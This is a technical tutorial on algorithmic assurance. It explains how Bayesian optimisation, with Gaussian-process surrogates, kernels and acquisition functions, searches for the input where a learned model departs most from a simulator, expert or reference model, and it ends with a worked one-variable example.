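# Using Bayesian optimisation to find where a learned model departs most from its target

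## What algorithmic assurance asks of a learned model

Algorithmic assurance is the problem of finding the input at which a trained model departs furthest from the rule it should reproduce. For example, a metallurgist who designs aluminium alloys may replace a slow simulator with a neural network trained on a thousand of the simulator's results. The network predicts almost instantly, but before relying on it, the metallurgist wants to know how wrong it can be.

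Gopakumar, Gupta and colleagues (2018) built such a network and coined the term in *Algorithmic Assurance*. Their simulator was Thermocalc, a proprietary program that computes which phases form in an alloy. A phase is a part of the metal with uniform physical and chemical properties, and the alloy's strength depends on which phases are present. The inputs were the percentages of chromium, copper, magnesium, titanium, zinc, manganese and silicon added to aluminium. The task was to find the mixture on which the network and the simulator disagreed most. The search found a mixture with an error about twice the largest in the training data.

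### The problem stated

The *target function*, a(x), is the rule that the model should reproduce for an input x. Its values come from a *gold standard*, which can be a simulator, a human expert, a laboratory measurement or a more trusted model. The *learned model*, A(x), is the trained approximation of a(x) and stays fixed throughout the search. For the alloy network, x is a mixture given as a list of seven percentages, a(x) might be the amount of one phase in that mixture, and Thermocalc is the gold standard.

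The *deviation*, f(x), is a number that measures how far the learned model is from the target at x. For a numerical output, Gopakumar and colleagues use the squared difference. The *search domain* is the set of inputs that matter to the user, such as the permitted range for each element. The problem is then to find the x in the search domain that maximises

f(x) = (a(x) − A(x))²

Each evaluation of the deviation is a *query* and requires one answer from the gold standard. It also requires running the learned model, but that uses almost no resources.

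The deviation f has no convenient formula that could be optimised with calculus, because a(x) is available only one answer at a time. A user can compute the slope of a neural network at any input but usually not the slope of a simulator or of an expert's judgement, so the slope of the difference is usually unavailable too. The deviation is usually both a black box and expensive, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) defines those terms. A function is a black box when it lacks known structure that would make it easy to optimise, and expensive when the budget allows only a limited number of evaluations, typically a few hundred.

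### Average error and largest error

Developers normally test a model by holding back part of their data and averaging the error over it. That average is a fair guide to how the model will do on further inputs of the same kind, but a poor guide to its largest error. Suppose a model is perfect except in a zone that fills one millionth of the search domain, where its squared error is 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.000001, and a test set of 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from the domain would miss the zone about 999 times in 1,000.

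*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) makes the same point for control engineering, where a network may replace an exact control law. A network with a low mean squared error can still have a high worst-case error, and engineers need a bound on that error to show that the controlled system stays stable and within its constraints.

According to *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022), conventional training often produces networks that do well on average but have bad zones, regions of the input space where the error is large. A theorem in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests why. If all we know about a target function is that neural networks can approximate it well, any method that learns from samples needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples to guarantee an error of ε or less everywhere, where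 d is the number of inputs. With seven inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies that requirement by 128. A particular simulator may be much easier to learn than the hardest function in this class, but a developer who knows nothing more about the target cannot count on that.

Reporting a test set's largest error instead of its average comes close to the model's worst deviation only if some test input lands where the model is bad. Gopakumar and colleagues estimate how many random inputs that takes. Let the bad zone be the set of inputs whose deviation is close to the maximum, r its width in each direction, R the width of the whole domain, and d the number of input variables. A random input falls in the zone with probability about (r/R)^d, so hitting it takes about (r/R)^(−d) random inputs on average. If the zone is 1% of the domain's width in each direction, that is 100³, or a million,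 for three input variables and 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, for the alloy network's seven.

At one minute per answer, a simulator would take nearly two years to answer a million queries and about 190 million years to answer 10¹⁴. These figures are averages, so after a million draws in the three-input case there is still a 37% chance that none has landed in the zone.

The estimate assumes a single compact zone that is equally narrow in every direction. If a model instead went wrong whenever copper and zinc took certain values, whatever the other five percentages were, the zone would be narrow in only two directions, and finding it would take 10,000 random inputs on average. So the formula is better read as showing how fast the number of inputs needed can grow with the number of variables than as a forecast for any one model. By contrast, for a given spread of errors, the precision of an estimated average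 error depends on the number of test inputs and hardly at all on the number of variables. A random test set of modest size can therefore estimate the average error well but fail completely to find the maximum.

### Spending queries where they count

Random search does not use the results of earlier queries. Gopakumar and colleagues improve on it by assuming that the target function and the learned model are both smooth, so their difference is smooth too. If two alloys are nearly identical, the network's errors on them should be similar. Each query therefore also gives information about nearby inputs, which a search can use to decide where to look next.

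Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods that can be used to find where a learned model deviates most from its target. It goes back to the 1960s, and engineers used it to design systems long before machine-learning researchers began using it to tune neural networks. It replaces most of the slow evaluations with predictions from a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model of the deviation fitted to the queries made so far. For any unqueried input, the surrogate predicts the deviation and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The surrogate is easy to confuse with the learned model, but it approximates that model's error rather than the simulator.

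The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a multi-dimensional bell curve. Before the first query, many shapes for the deviation are plausible. Each query rules out the shapes that do not fit the observed value, and the remaining shapes give a mean and a spread at every other input.

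How far a query's influence extends depends on the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the Gaussian process relates the values at two inputs. In most kernels the relation is strong for nearby inputs and weakens with distance. The experiments in *Algorithmic Assurance* used the squared exponential kernel, which assumes that the function is very smooth (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*). If the true deviation has a narrow spike and the kernel makes such spikes unlikely, the surrogate's uncertainty will be low where the model fails.

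An *acquisition function* turns the surrogate's output into a decision. It gives every candidate input a score, and the input with the highest score becomes the next query. Finding that input takes computing time but no answers from the gold standard. The score has to balance two aims:

- *Exploitation* means querying where the predicted deviation is already high. A search that did only this could spend its whole budget around the first bad input it met.
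- *Exploration* means querying where the uncertainty is high. On its own it would spread queries over the entire domain, including large areas where the model is plainly fine.

The full procedure is a loop:

1. Query a small initial set of inputs spread over the search domain, often chosen at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the deviations observed so far.
3. Choose the input with the highest acquisition score.
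4. Query it: get the gold standard's answer, run the learned model on the same input and compute the deviation.
5. Add the result to the data and refit the surrogate, then choose again, until the budget runs out or some other stopping rule applies.

The search returns the queried input with the largest deviation. Frazier illustrates one round with a function of a single variable and three exact observations. The surrogate's uncertainty is zero at the three observed points and grows between them. The acquisition score in this example, expected improvement, is also zero at those points, because repeating an exact query gives no new information. The score tends to be larger where the uncertainty and the predicted value are both high, and the next query is made where the score is highest.

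*Simple regret* is the true largest deviation minus the largest deviation the search has found so far. If the largest deviation in the domain is 0.7 and the search has found 0.6, the simple regret is 0.1. Nobody can compute it in a real search, because the true maximum is unknown, but theorists can bound its likely size under stated assumptions about the deviation.

Gopakumar and colleagues write that, in their experience, Bayesian optimisation commonly reaches the maximum within tens of queries per input variable. For seven variables that means somewhere in the hundreds of queries, compared with 10¹⁴ for random search under the 1% assumption. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian optimisation, because the first figure is a rule of thumb from problems where the search went well and the second follows from an unfavourable geometry. According to Frazier's tutorial, most successful applications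 of Bayesian optimisation have no more than about 20 input variables.

### Origin, and a neighbouring problem

Shivapratap Gopakumar, Sunil Gupta, Santu Rana, Vu Nguyen and Svetha Venkatesh, of Deakin University in Australia, presented the 2018 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference then known as NIPS. They listed the notion of algorithmic assurance as their first contribution. Next came a method for models with one or several outputs, and tests on alloys and handwritten digits.

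The referees largely agreed with that order of importance. In the published NIPS reviews of *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018), one referee described the method as "mainly a combination of well-known algorithms" and, after reading the authors' reply, named the innovative application as the paper's strongest feature. Another found the idea very original but pointed out that researchers had combined Bayesian optimisation with a hedging algorithm, a rule for dividing effort among competing options, in 2011. The verdict seems fair, because Bayesian optimisation was decades old by 2018 and the paper's main contribution was to apply it to a model's own error.

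A third referee asked what happens if checking the model takes more expert labelling than training it did, and why the new answers aren't used to improve the model. The problem statement leaves both questions open. Retraining produces a different model whose largest error is again unknown, so the new model would have to be checked too. Bemporad's procedure repeats this cycle. It finds the input with the largest error, adds it to the training data and refits the network, until the largest error falls below a chosen threshold or the budget runs out. Algorithmic assurance in the 2018 sense only checks the model and does not change it.

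The term "algorithmic assurance" has since acquired a second meaning. *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* (2020) uses it for the task of finding all the inputs at which the deviation f(x) stays below a threshold, rather than the input at which f(x) is largest.

*Active testing* also chooses which inputs to label for a fixed model, but it uses the labels to estimate average performance. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced the framework in *Active Testing*. They favour test inputs on which they expect a high loss, then reweight the results so that the estimated average is not biased towards hard cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to large language models in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, and report saving 22.9% of the labelling budget on average compared with uniform sampling.

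Ha, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *ALT-MAS*, apply the same idea to classifiers, estimating accuracy, precision and recall over a test set from a small number of labels. They also object to the aim of the 2018 paper, *Algorithmic Assurance*, calling worst-case search "an overkill because the worst case is often just an outlier". The objection carries some weight because three of the four *ALT-MAS* authors (Gupta, Rana and Venkatesh) also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

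Whether they are right depends on how people will use the model. A hospital comparing two image classifiers on its usual mix of patients has good reason to care most about average performance. But the metallurgist who searches a network's predictions for the strongest possible alloy will tend to pick mixtures whose strength the network overestimates, and so may run into its large errors far more often than a random test set would suggest.

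## Choosing the gold standard, the error measure and the input range

Before the first query, the user has to decide where the target's values come from, how to measure the model's error against them, and which inputs to search. These choices define the function f(x) that the search maximises, so a longer search cannot correct for a bad choice.

### Where the right answers come from

A simulator is the easiest gold standard to work with. Each query uses computing time, and many simulators always give the same answer for the same input, so there is no noise. The simulator still has its own error, however. Suppose the simulator is always within 0.1 of reality, and the largest difference between the learned model and the simulator is 0.6. Then the model is at least 0.5 away from reality at the input where that difference occurs, and at most 0.7 away anywhere in the domain.

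A known limit on the simulator's error therefore carries over to the result, but someone has to establish that limit. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives such limits statistically. The limits bound the gap between a simple model and the average behaviour of a noisier system, separately for each state and control input, and hold with a stated probability. Without such a limit, a large deviation may come from an error in the simulator. A search will often end at such errors, because f(x) is large wherever the learned model and the simulator disagree, whichever of them is wrong.

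With a human expert, each query takes some of a skilled person's time. Experts are also noisy, since two of them may disagree and one may answer the same question differently a week later. Gopakumar and colleagues allow for noise by assuming that each observed deviation is the true one plus a random error of constant variance. That assumption fits a squared difference poorly. If the expert's answer is a(x) plus a normally distributed error with variance σ², the observed squared difference has

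- mean (a(x) − A(x))² + σ²
- variance 4(a(x) − A(x))²σ² + 2σ⁴

Noise of variance σ² in the expert's answers raises each squared deviation by σ² on average. The squared deviation is also noisier where the deviation is larger, so it is least reliable at the inputs we are searching for. Averaging several answers before squaring reduces σ², but it doesn't correct a mistake that the expert makes every time.

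Physical measurement has the same kind of noise, and each query needs a real trial. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to find the largest gap between a simulator and a real four-legged robot. Here the simulator is the model under test and the robot is the gold standard. Subtracting the gap from the safety margin in simulation gives a lower limit on the real robot's margin. However, a badly calibrated instrument shifts every measurement, and the search would not reveal the error.

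The gold standard can also be another model. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, look for the largest deviation from a *reference model* that people already regard as safe. They list three kinds:

- *Existing models from the field.* Lenders have long used the FICO credit score, and doctors use the CHADS₂ score for the risk of stroke. Thousands of practitioners know how such models behave.
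- *Interpretable models that experts have checked.* In chip manufacturing, process engineers like decision trees because they can follow the tree's logic and explain it to their superiors.
- *Models with a long record of testing or use.* A company that updates the software in an approved medical device may have to show the US regulator that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one. A small maximum deviation would be evidence of that.

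Bayesian optimisation is worth using only when the reference model is slow. A reference model usually returns its output immediately, with almost no computation and no noise, so a user can run millions of queries and, for some kinds of model, even compute the largest deviation exactly.

However, a reference model has less authority than a measurement. Wei and colleagues stress that a large deviation is not necessarily a safety risk, because the new model may have picked up a useful pattern that the old one lacks. They treat a deviation as a reason to investigate, and are as interested in the input that produces it as in its size. In one of their mortgage examples, an expert might well agree with the new model's prediction. They also warn that a developer could pick a reference that hides the new model's faults, and suggest that using more than one may help. Errors that both models share are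 harder to deal with, because f(x) is close to zero there and the search will pass over them.

### When the target itself is an estimate

Sometimes nobody can supply a(x) on demand. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, looked for choices between lotteries in which people depart from expected utility theory, the standard economic model of rational choice under risk. Their target was the true rate at which people pick each lottery, but they had only a record of human decisions on nearly 10,000 menus of lotteries. They trained a neural network on this record and used its predictions, â(x), in place of a(x).

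They prove that the maximum found in this way differs from the true one by at most

δ + ν + 3K · max |â(x) − a(x)|

Here δ and ν allow for imperfect optimisation, and K is a limit on how steeply the error measure can change. If K is 2 and the network's largest error is 0.05, the reported maximum could be wrong by 0.3 even with perfect optimisation. The last term is awkward because it contains the largest error of a learned model, which is what algorithmic assurance sets out to find.

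Collecting new data can avoid this circularity. Mullainathan and Rambachan recruited new participants and gave them the choices the search had found, with real incentives. The participants violated the theory about as often as people do in the Allais paradox, its best-known counterexample. Mullainathan and Rambachan call this check preliminary, but it is the right kind of check, because an estimated target can suggest where a model fails, and new answers at those few inputs can then confirm or refute the suggestion.

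### Turning a disagreement into a number

For a numerical output, the usual error measures are the squared difference and the absolute difference. Both are largest at the same input, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* uses the absolute difference to check a model that predicts the performance of configurable software. The absolute difference keeps the output's units, whereas squaring turns an error of 0.6 into 0.36. But it has a kink wherever the error changes sign, which a smooth kernel fits poorly. Squaring avoids the kink but makes high peaks steeper relative to everything else.

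Wei and colleagues require that the deviation never decrease as the two outputs move apart, and suggest that it may be desirable to treat both directions alike. For the metallurgist, though, an alloy that turns out weaker than predicted is worse than one that turns out stronger. Bemporad therefore also computes separate maxima for over-prediction and under-prediction. A Bayesian search can do the same by maximising A(x) − a(x) and then a(x) − A(x). The two searches can share their data, because each evaluation of the gold standard gives the signed difference.

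Some models may decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Wei and colleagues give such a refusal a fixed deviation that is lower than the maximum, and possibly lower than that of a typical bad error, so that abstaining is penalised less than guessing badly.

For a classifier, setting f(x) to 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong gives the search very little information. Suppose someone rotates an image by 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and a two-class model's probability for the correct class falls from 0.97 to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.45. The label errors are 0, 0, 0 and 1, whereas 1 minus the probability gives 0.03, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.55. After three queries, the second measure already shows the deviation rising with the angle, which directs the search towards larger angles. The label errors so far are all zero, as they would be for a perfect classifier, and a surrogate fitted to them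 gives no basis for predicting a higher value anywhere. Only the surrogate's uncertainty can then guide the search, which spreads queries over the domain until one happens to hit an error.

For this reason, Wei and colleagues compare the scores that determine the labels, such as predicted probabilities. If an expert gives only labels, the deviation can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the expert's label, though it will still jump where that label changes.

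Engineers who test control systems had already met this problem. *Falsification* is the search for a situation in which a system breaks a stated requirement. According to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), the most prominent approach replaces pass or fail with a number for how close the system came to failing. For a car that must stay at least two metres behind the vehicle ahead, the number could be the smallest distance during the drive minus two metres. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses a score of this kind, positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and searches for its lowest value with Bayesian optimisation.

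Designing the score takes knowledge of the system, and even a numerical score can be uninformative. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) describes a benchmark in which the score changes almost in steps unless the system is in third gear. The score's slope can then be zero, which makes the problem difficult for methods that follow the slope.

The choice of score can also change which input counts as the worst. For example, the reference model might give a probability of 0.5 and the new model 0.9 on one input, while they give 0.001 and 0.05 on another. The first input is much worse by difference in probability (0.4 against 0.049), but the second is worse by difference in log-odds (4.0 against 2.2), where log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are the better choice if confusing a one-in-a-thousand risk with a one-in-twenty risk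 would be a serious mistake.

### Searching over conditions instead of single inputs

The input x can be a single case for the model or a setting applied to a whole dataset, such as a rotation angle. With a setting, f(x) is the model's error rate over the transformed dataset. In Gopakumar and colleagues' digit experiment, for example, x describes how far each image is sheared and rotated.

Nguyen and Gupta (2024), in *Few-shot Algorithm Assurance*, use five settings for image classifiers:

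| Distortion | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 0 to 90 degrees |
| Scale | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Horizontal shift | 20% left to 20% right |
| Vertical shift | 20% up to 20% down |
| Brightness | 0.7 to 1.3 |

This has three advantages. The search covers only five numbers, whereas a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072. The error rate over thousands of images changes gradually, even though each predicted label is either right or wrong. The gold standard also requires no extra work, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a 20-degree turn and keeps its label. The slow step is instead running the learned model, which has to process the whole dataset for every query.

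The search finds a bad condition, which is a weaker result than finding a worst input. A classifier that is 95% accurate under its worst condition still misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images, and the search does not identify any of them.

The dataset also has to be large. Nguyen and Gupta point out that a model may classify ten distorted images perfectly and still fall below the required accuracy on a larger set. A model with a true accuracy of 80% classifies all ten correctly about 11% of the time. When Nguyen and Gupta cut the set from 10,000 handwritten digits to 50, their method's F1 score for telling acceptable distortions from unacceptable ones fell from 0.74 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

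Settings can also describe hardware. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated neural networks for physics problems that run partly on optical processors. Their x is a set of 32 quantities that vary between manufactured devices, such as lens alignment, and f(x) is the mean relative error over a set of test problems. They took two precautions that any similar search could copy.

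As one precaution, Roy and colleagues chose the worst setting on 64 problems and reported its error on the others, because a setting may look worst partly because of the problems sampled. The other precaution concerns random manufacturing errors, which differ between devices with the same settings. The main search held one draw of these errors fixed. The team then tested the chosen setting with 20 fresh draws, and its mean error still exceeded that of the worst of 200 random devices for 116 of the 120 networks. For the remaining four, the random errors mattered as much as the settings, so the search result was partly fitted to the one draw.

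Their results also show how an error measure can lead the search to errors that don't matter. When the task was to predict the flow in a closed cavity, the large errors that the search found came mostly from a constant added to the whole pressure field, which has no physical meaning in a closed cavity. By the original measure, the error of the device found by the search was up to 3.10 times that of the worst of 200 random devices. After the team subtracted the mean pressure, the highest ratio fell to 2.15, though the search still beat random testing for all 30 networks on this task.

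### Which inputs count

The largest error depends on the search domain, so a reported maximum can be interpreted only if the domain is stated. For example, when the target is a(x) = x² and the learned model is a straight line, the line with the smallest mean squared error on the interval from 0 to 1 is A(x) = x − 1/6. Its root-mean-square error there is 0.075, and its largest error is 0.167, at both ends of the interval. On the interval from 0 to 2, the same line has a largest error of 2.17, 13 times as large, because at x = 2 the target is 4 and the line gives 1.83. Extending the original interval only to 1.1 raises the largest error to 0.28.

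Wei and colleagues call their search domain the *certification set*. It should contain every input the model might receive, however improbable. A body temperature of 27°C belongs in the set for a medical model, because severe hypothermia is rare but possible. The set may also extend beyond the training data, for example to women when the developers trained the model only on men. Wei and colleagues deliberately ignore how probable each input is, because harmful outputs often arise from cases that the data gave no reason to expect. They accept that the resulting maximum deviation may be more pessimistic than necessary.

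For a table with a few columns, the certification set can simply be every combination of permitted values. That does not work for images, because almost every combination of pixel values looks like static. Wei and colleagues suggest starting from known data points x₁, …, xₙ and including everything within a distance r of at least one of them:

C = {x : ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ r for some i}

This set is the union of balls of radius r around the data points, which need no labels. When r = 0, it contains only the data points, and as r grows it eventually covers the whole input space.

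Depending on the model, the radius r can have a large effect on the maximum deviation or none. On mortgage data, Wei and colleagues found that the maximum deviation of logistic regression and of additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, was larger for r above zero than for the data points alone. It jumped at r = 1, because a categorical input, such as the type of credit score, can then change to any other value. For decision trees and random forests, the maximum was the same at every radius. A user who does not know which pattern to expect can report the maximum for several radii.

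A union of balls also complicates the search. The theory in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* assumes a convex domain, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and a union of separate balls is not convex. In practice, a user can maximise the acquisition function in each ball and keep the highest-scoring point, since this step does not query the gold standard.

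Simple shapes such as boxes and balls can include inputs that could never occur. Wei and colleagues give an example from census data with separate columns for sex and family role, where a box would allow a male wife. A deviation at such an input inflates the maximum but is irrelevant to the model in use. They distinguish these impossible inputs, which should be excluded, from merely implausible ones, which should be kept. Rules can exclude only the contradictions that someone has anticipated.

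Other inputs can occur but have no right answer. Gopakumar and colleagues dropped the digit 9 from their experiment because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. If they had kept it, the search could have found a large "error" on images that no human could label either. Heavy blur and noise cause the same problem gradually, and no single rule determines when an image stops being a fair test.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, handle this with a second objective. They combine four kinds of distortion at six levels each, giving 1,296 combinations, and look for those that reduce a model's performance most while keeping the inputs close to the originals. Their search returns a set of combinations for which neither goal can be improved without worsening the other.

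They tested every combination on image, text and code tasks, so they knew the full set of best trade-offs in advance. They scored each search by how early it found them, with 1 as the ideal. *TESTNAV* scored between 0.65 and 0.73, and a random order scored about 0.5. A search that maximised only the loss of performance scored between 0.19 and 0.38, worse than random, because it favoured inputs that were damaged beyond recognition. This measure favours a search with both goals, since it counts only the best trade-offs between them, but the poor result of the search with one goal is still a reason for caution when maximising error over a wide range of inputs.

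The second objective also requires choosing how to measure closeness to the original. For the image task, Arif and colleagues tried two standard measures, and each gave 27 best trade-offs. Four of the 27 combined three kinds of distortion under one measure, compared with 14 under the other.

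## Running the search one query at a time

The search begins once the user has defined the deviation and the domain. The choices made at each step affect whether the search finds the worst input and how soon.

### The initial queries

The initial inputs should cover the whole domain, but random points tend to clump, and two standard designs avoid this. A *Latin hypercube* divides each variable's range into as many intervals as there are points and puts exactly one point in each interval. A *Sobol sequence* is a sequence of points constructed to fill a space more evenly than random ones. According to *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes Bayesian optimisation software for the R language, too few initial points can leave the surrogate degenerate and its proposals poor, while too many use up evaluations that the guided search needs.

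Most users size the initial batch by a rule of thumb. Meta's Ax software starts with 5 points whatever the number of variables, and another common rule asks for 10 per variable, which would mean 70 for the alloy network. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) counted the queries, including initial ones, that a search needed to reach the maximum of a function on a three-variable grid of 1,331 points. The average was about 94 with 1 initial point, 76 with 16 and 81 with 35, so starting with too many points added fewer queries than starting with too few. In a four-variable test about 3 initial points were enough, and replacing random points with a Latin hypercube or Sobol design saved between 1.4 and 2 queries.

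Cheon and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of a small batch to queries at the corners of the domain. A Gaussian process is most uncertain far from its data, and in a box the farthest points are usually corners. A search with little data therefore queries one corner after another before it tries the interior, and a box with seven variables has 128 corners. In their example the maximum lay well inside the box, so those queries were wasted. A search for deviation may waste fewer queries, because a learned model can depart most from its target at the edge of its range, as the straight line fitted to x² did.

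The user can also add inputs by hand. Yu and colleagues suggest expert-guided tests as an alternative to random ones. In a deviation search, these could be the inputs on which the expert already distrusts the model.

### What the surrogate computes

Suppose the search has queried n inputs and observed a deviation at each. For any other input x, the Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the deviation. In the form that Gopakumar and colleagues use, its mean and variance are

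μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ kₓ

The symbols mean the following:

- k(x, x′) is the kernel, which gives the covariance between the deviations at two inputs before any query.
- y is the column of n observed deviations.
- kₓ is the column of n kernel values between x and each queried input, and ᵀ turns it into a row.
- K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between the queried inputs themselves.
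- v is the variance of the noise in each observation, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If a simulator always gives the same output for the same input, v is zero. Software usually adds a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸ anyway, because two nearly identical inputs make K hard to invert accurately.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed deviations, and queries close to x usually get the largest weights. When x is far from every query, all the entries of kₓ are close to zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to its starting value k(x, x). Zero is a poor guess for a quantity that is never negative, so users often standardise the observations first, which makes the prediction far from every query equal to the average observation.

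With the kernel fixed, σ(x) depends only on where the queries were made, because the observed deviations y do not appear in the variance formula. A large deviation therefore has the same effect on the uncertainty around it as a small one. The observed values can change the uncertainty only when the user refits the kernel.

The number of operations needed to invert the matrix grows as n³. For a few hundred queries, the inversion takes far less than a second, which is negligible compared with a simulator that takes a minute per answer.

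### Kernels and length scales

Two kernels dominate in practice. If r is the distance between two inputs, the *squared exponential* kernel is

k(r) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

and the *Matérn-5/2* kernel is

k(r) = s² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

In both kernels, s² is the variance before any query, and the *length scale* ℓ sets how far a query's influence extends. At a distance of one length scale, the correlation is 0.61 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.52 under the Matérn kernel. At three length scales, it is 0.01 and 0.03 respectively.

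The kernels imply different degrees of smoothness, although these numbers look similar. Functions drawn from a squared exponential process have derivatives of every order, whereas Matérn-5/2 functions have only two. As a result, the squared exponential surrogate has much less uncertainty between queries. For two exact queries 0.4 apart, with ℓ = 0.5 and s² = 1, σ at the midpoint is 0.11 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.22 under the Matérn kernel.

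If the deviation is that smooth, the extra confidence saves queries. But many neural networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the deviation has kinks even where the target has none. The Matérn kernel is safer for such a model.

Gopakumar and colleagues see the surrogate's smoothing as an advantage. They argue that, given the same queries, the search is less likely to converge on a narrow peak than on a wide one, and that a wide region of high deviation may help explain why the model fails. That is reasonable if the goal is to repair the model, but finding its largest error requires finding the narrow peak too.

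The user rarely knows the length scale in advance, and usually fits a separate one for each variable. A long length scale means that the deviation hardly changes with that variable. The standard method chooses the settings that maximise the *log marginal likelihood*, the log-probability of the observed deviations under the kernel:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + vI| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term falls when the observations are implausible under the kernel. The second penalises kernels so flexible that they could fit almost any observations, and the last is a constant. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) gives a typical setup for a search over two variables that each run from 0 to 2. It uses a Matérn-5/2 kernel, lets each length scale vary between 0.01 and 10, and repeats the maximisation from several starting values because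 the likelihood can have more than one peak.

A bad fit often shows as a length scale stuck at one of its permitted limits. When the length scale is too short, the surrogate is flat except for a bump at each query, and the search does little better than an evenly spaced grid. A more direct check of the fit is to leave out each query in turn and use the rest to predict its deviation. If the surrogate is sound, about 95% of the omitted deviations should fall within two standard deviations of their predictions.

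A length scale that is too long is more dangerous because it makes the surrogate underestimate its uncertainty. With a squared exponential kernel, unit variance and exact queries at 0.2 and 0.8, σ at the midpoint is 0.89 for a length scale of 0.2 but only 0.06 for a length scale of 1, which would give a spike there almost no probability.

A deviation search can easily go wrong if all the initial queries land where the model is accurate. The deviations are then small and nearly equal, so the likelihood is highest for a small variance s² and a long length scale ℓ, and the surrogate predicts that the model is accurate everywhere. Setting a minimum for s² and a maximum for ℓ gives some protection against this.

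Another protection is to use many plausible kernel settings instead of the single best fit. *α-PFN* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to draw settings at random in proportion to how well they explain the data, compute the acquisition score under each, and average the scores. In the four-variable test by Cheon and colleagues, averaging over settings reduced the queries needed with expected improvement (an acquisition function defined below) from 20.7 to 17.0.

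### Scoring the candidates

The *upper confidence bound* is the simplest acquisition function:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The score is pure exploitation when the multiplier β is 0 and almost pure exploration when β is very large. Its advantage is that β makes the trade-off explicit. It also has well-developed theory, and Gopakumar and colleagues base their convergence analysis on it. Its drawback is that the user must choose β.

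*Expected improvement* removes most of that choice. If f⁺ is the largest deviation found so far, the score is the average amount by which a query at x would beat it, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f⁺)/σ(x)

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The score has the same units as the deviation, so a user can judge whether the next query is worth running. However, as *α-PFN* points out, expected improvement is myopic because it counts only the immediate gain. A query that is unlikely to set a new record but would show where the maximum lies gets a low score. *Entropy search* scores a query by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the location of the maximum, but that score has no simple formula and is slow to approximate.

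*Thompson sampling* draws one random function from the Gaussian process, given the data so far, and queries the input where that function is highest. Each input is therefore queried with the probability, under the Gaussian process, that it is the maximum. The method has no multiplier to set, and a user with several simulators can draw several functions and run the queries at the same time. Cheon and colleagues found that its results hardly depended on the number of initial points. But it had higher regret than the other scores in their experiments, so they recommend it mainly to users who can't tune the size of the initial batch.

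The user still has to find the maximum of whichever score they choose, and the score usually has many peaks. A grid is enough for two variables. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* uses 41 values for each, or 1,681 points. The same grid for the alloy network's seven variables would have about 195 billion points. The usual alternative is to start from many random inputs and climb from each to the nearest peak. Missing a peak at this stage only makes the next query somewhat less useful.

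### One step by hand

Suppose there is one input variable between 0 and 1, and two exact queries have given deviations of 0.1 at x = 0.2 and 0.5 at x = 0.8. The kernel is squared exponential with ℓ = 0.2 and s² = 1, so

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/0.08)

To keep the arithmetic short, consider only three candidates for the next query: 0, 0.5 and 1.

The two queried inputs are 0.6 apart, so the kernel value between them is exp(−4.5) = 0.011. They are almost unrelated, and K⁻¹y comes out as 0.094 and 0.499, close to the deviations themselves. The candidate at 0.5 is 0.3 from each queried input, which gives a kernel value of exp(−1.125) = 0.325 in both cases. Its mean is therefore

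μ(0.5) = 0.325 × 0.094 + 0.325 × 0.499 = 0.193

and its variance is

σ²(0.5) = 1 − 2 × 0.325²/(1 + 0.011) = 0.79

so σ(0.5) is 0.89. The same calculation for the other candidates gives this table:

| Candidate | μ | σ | UCB, β = 2 | UCB, β = 0.5 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.795 | 1.648 | 0.455 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.890 | 1.972 | 0.637 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.795 | 1.893 | 0.700 | 0.228 |

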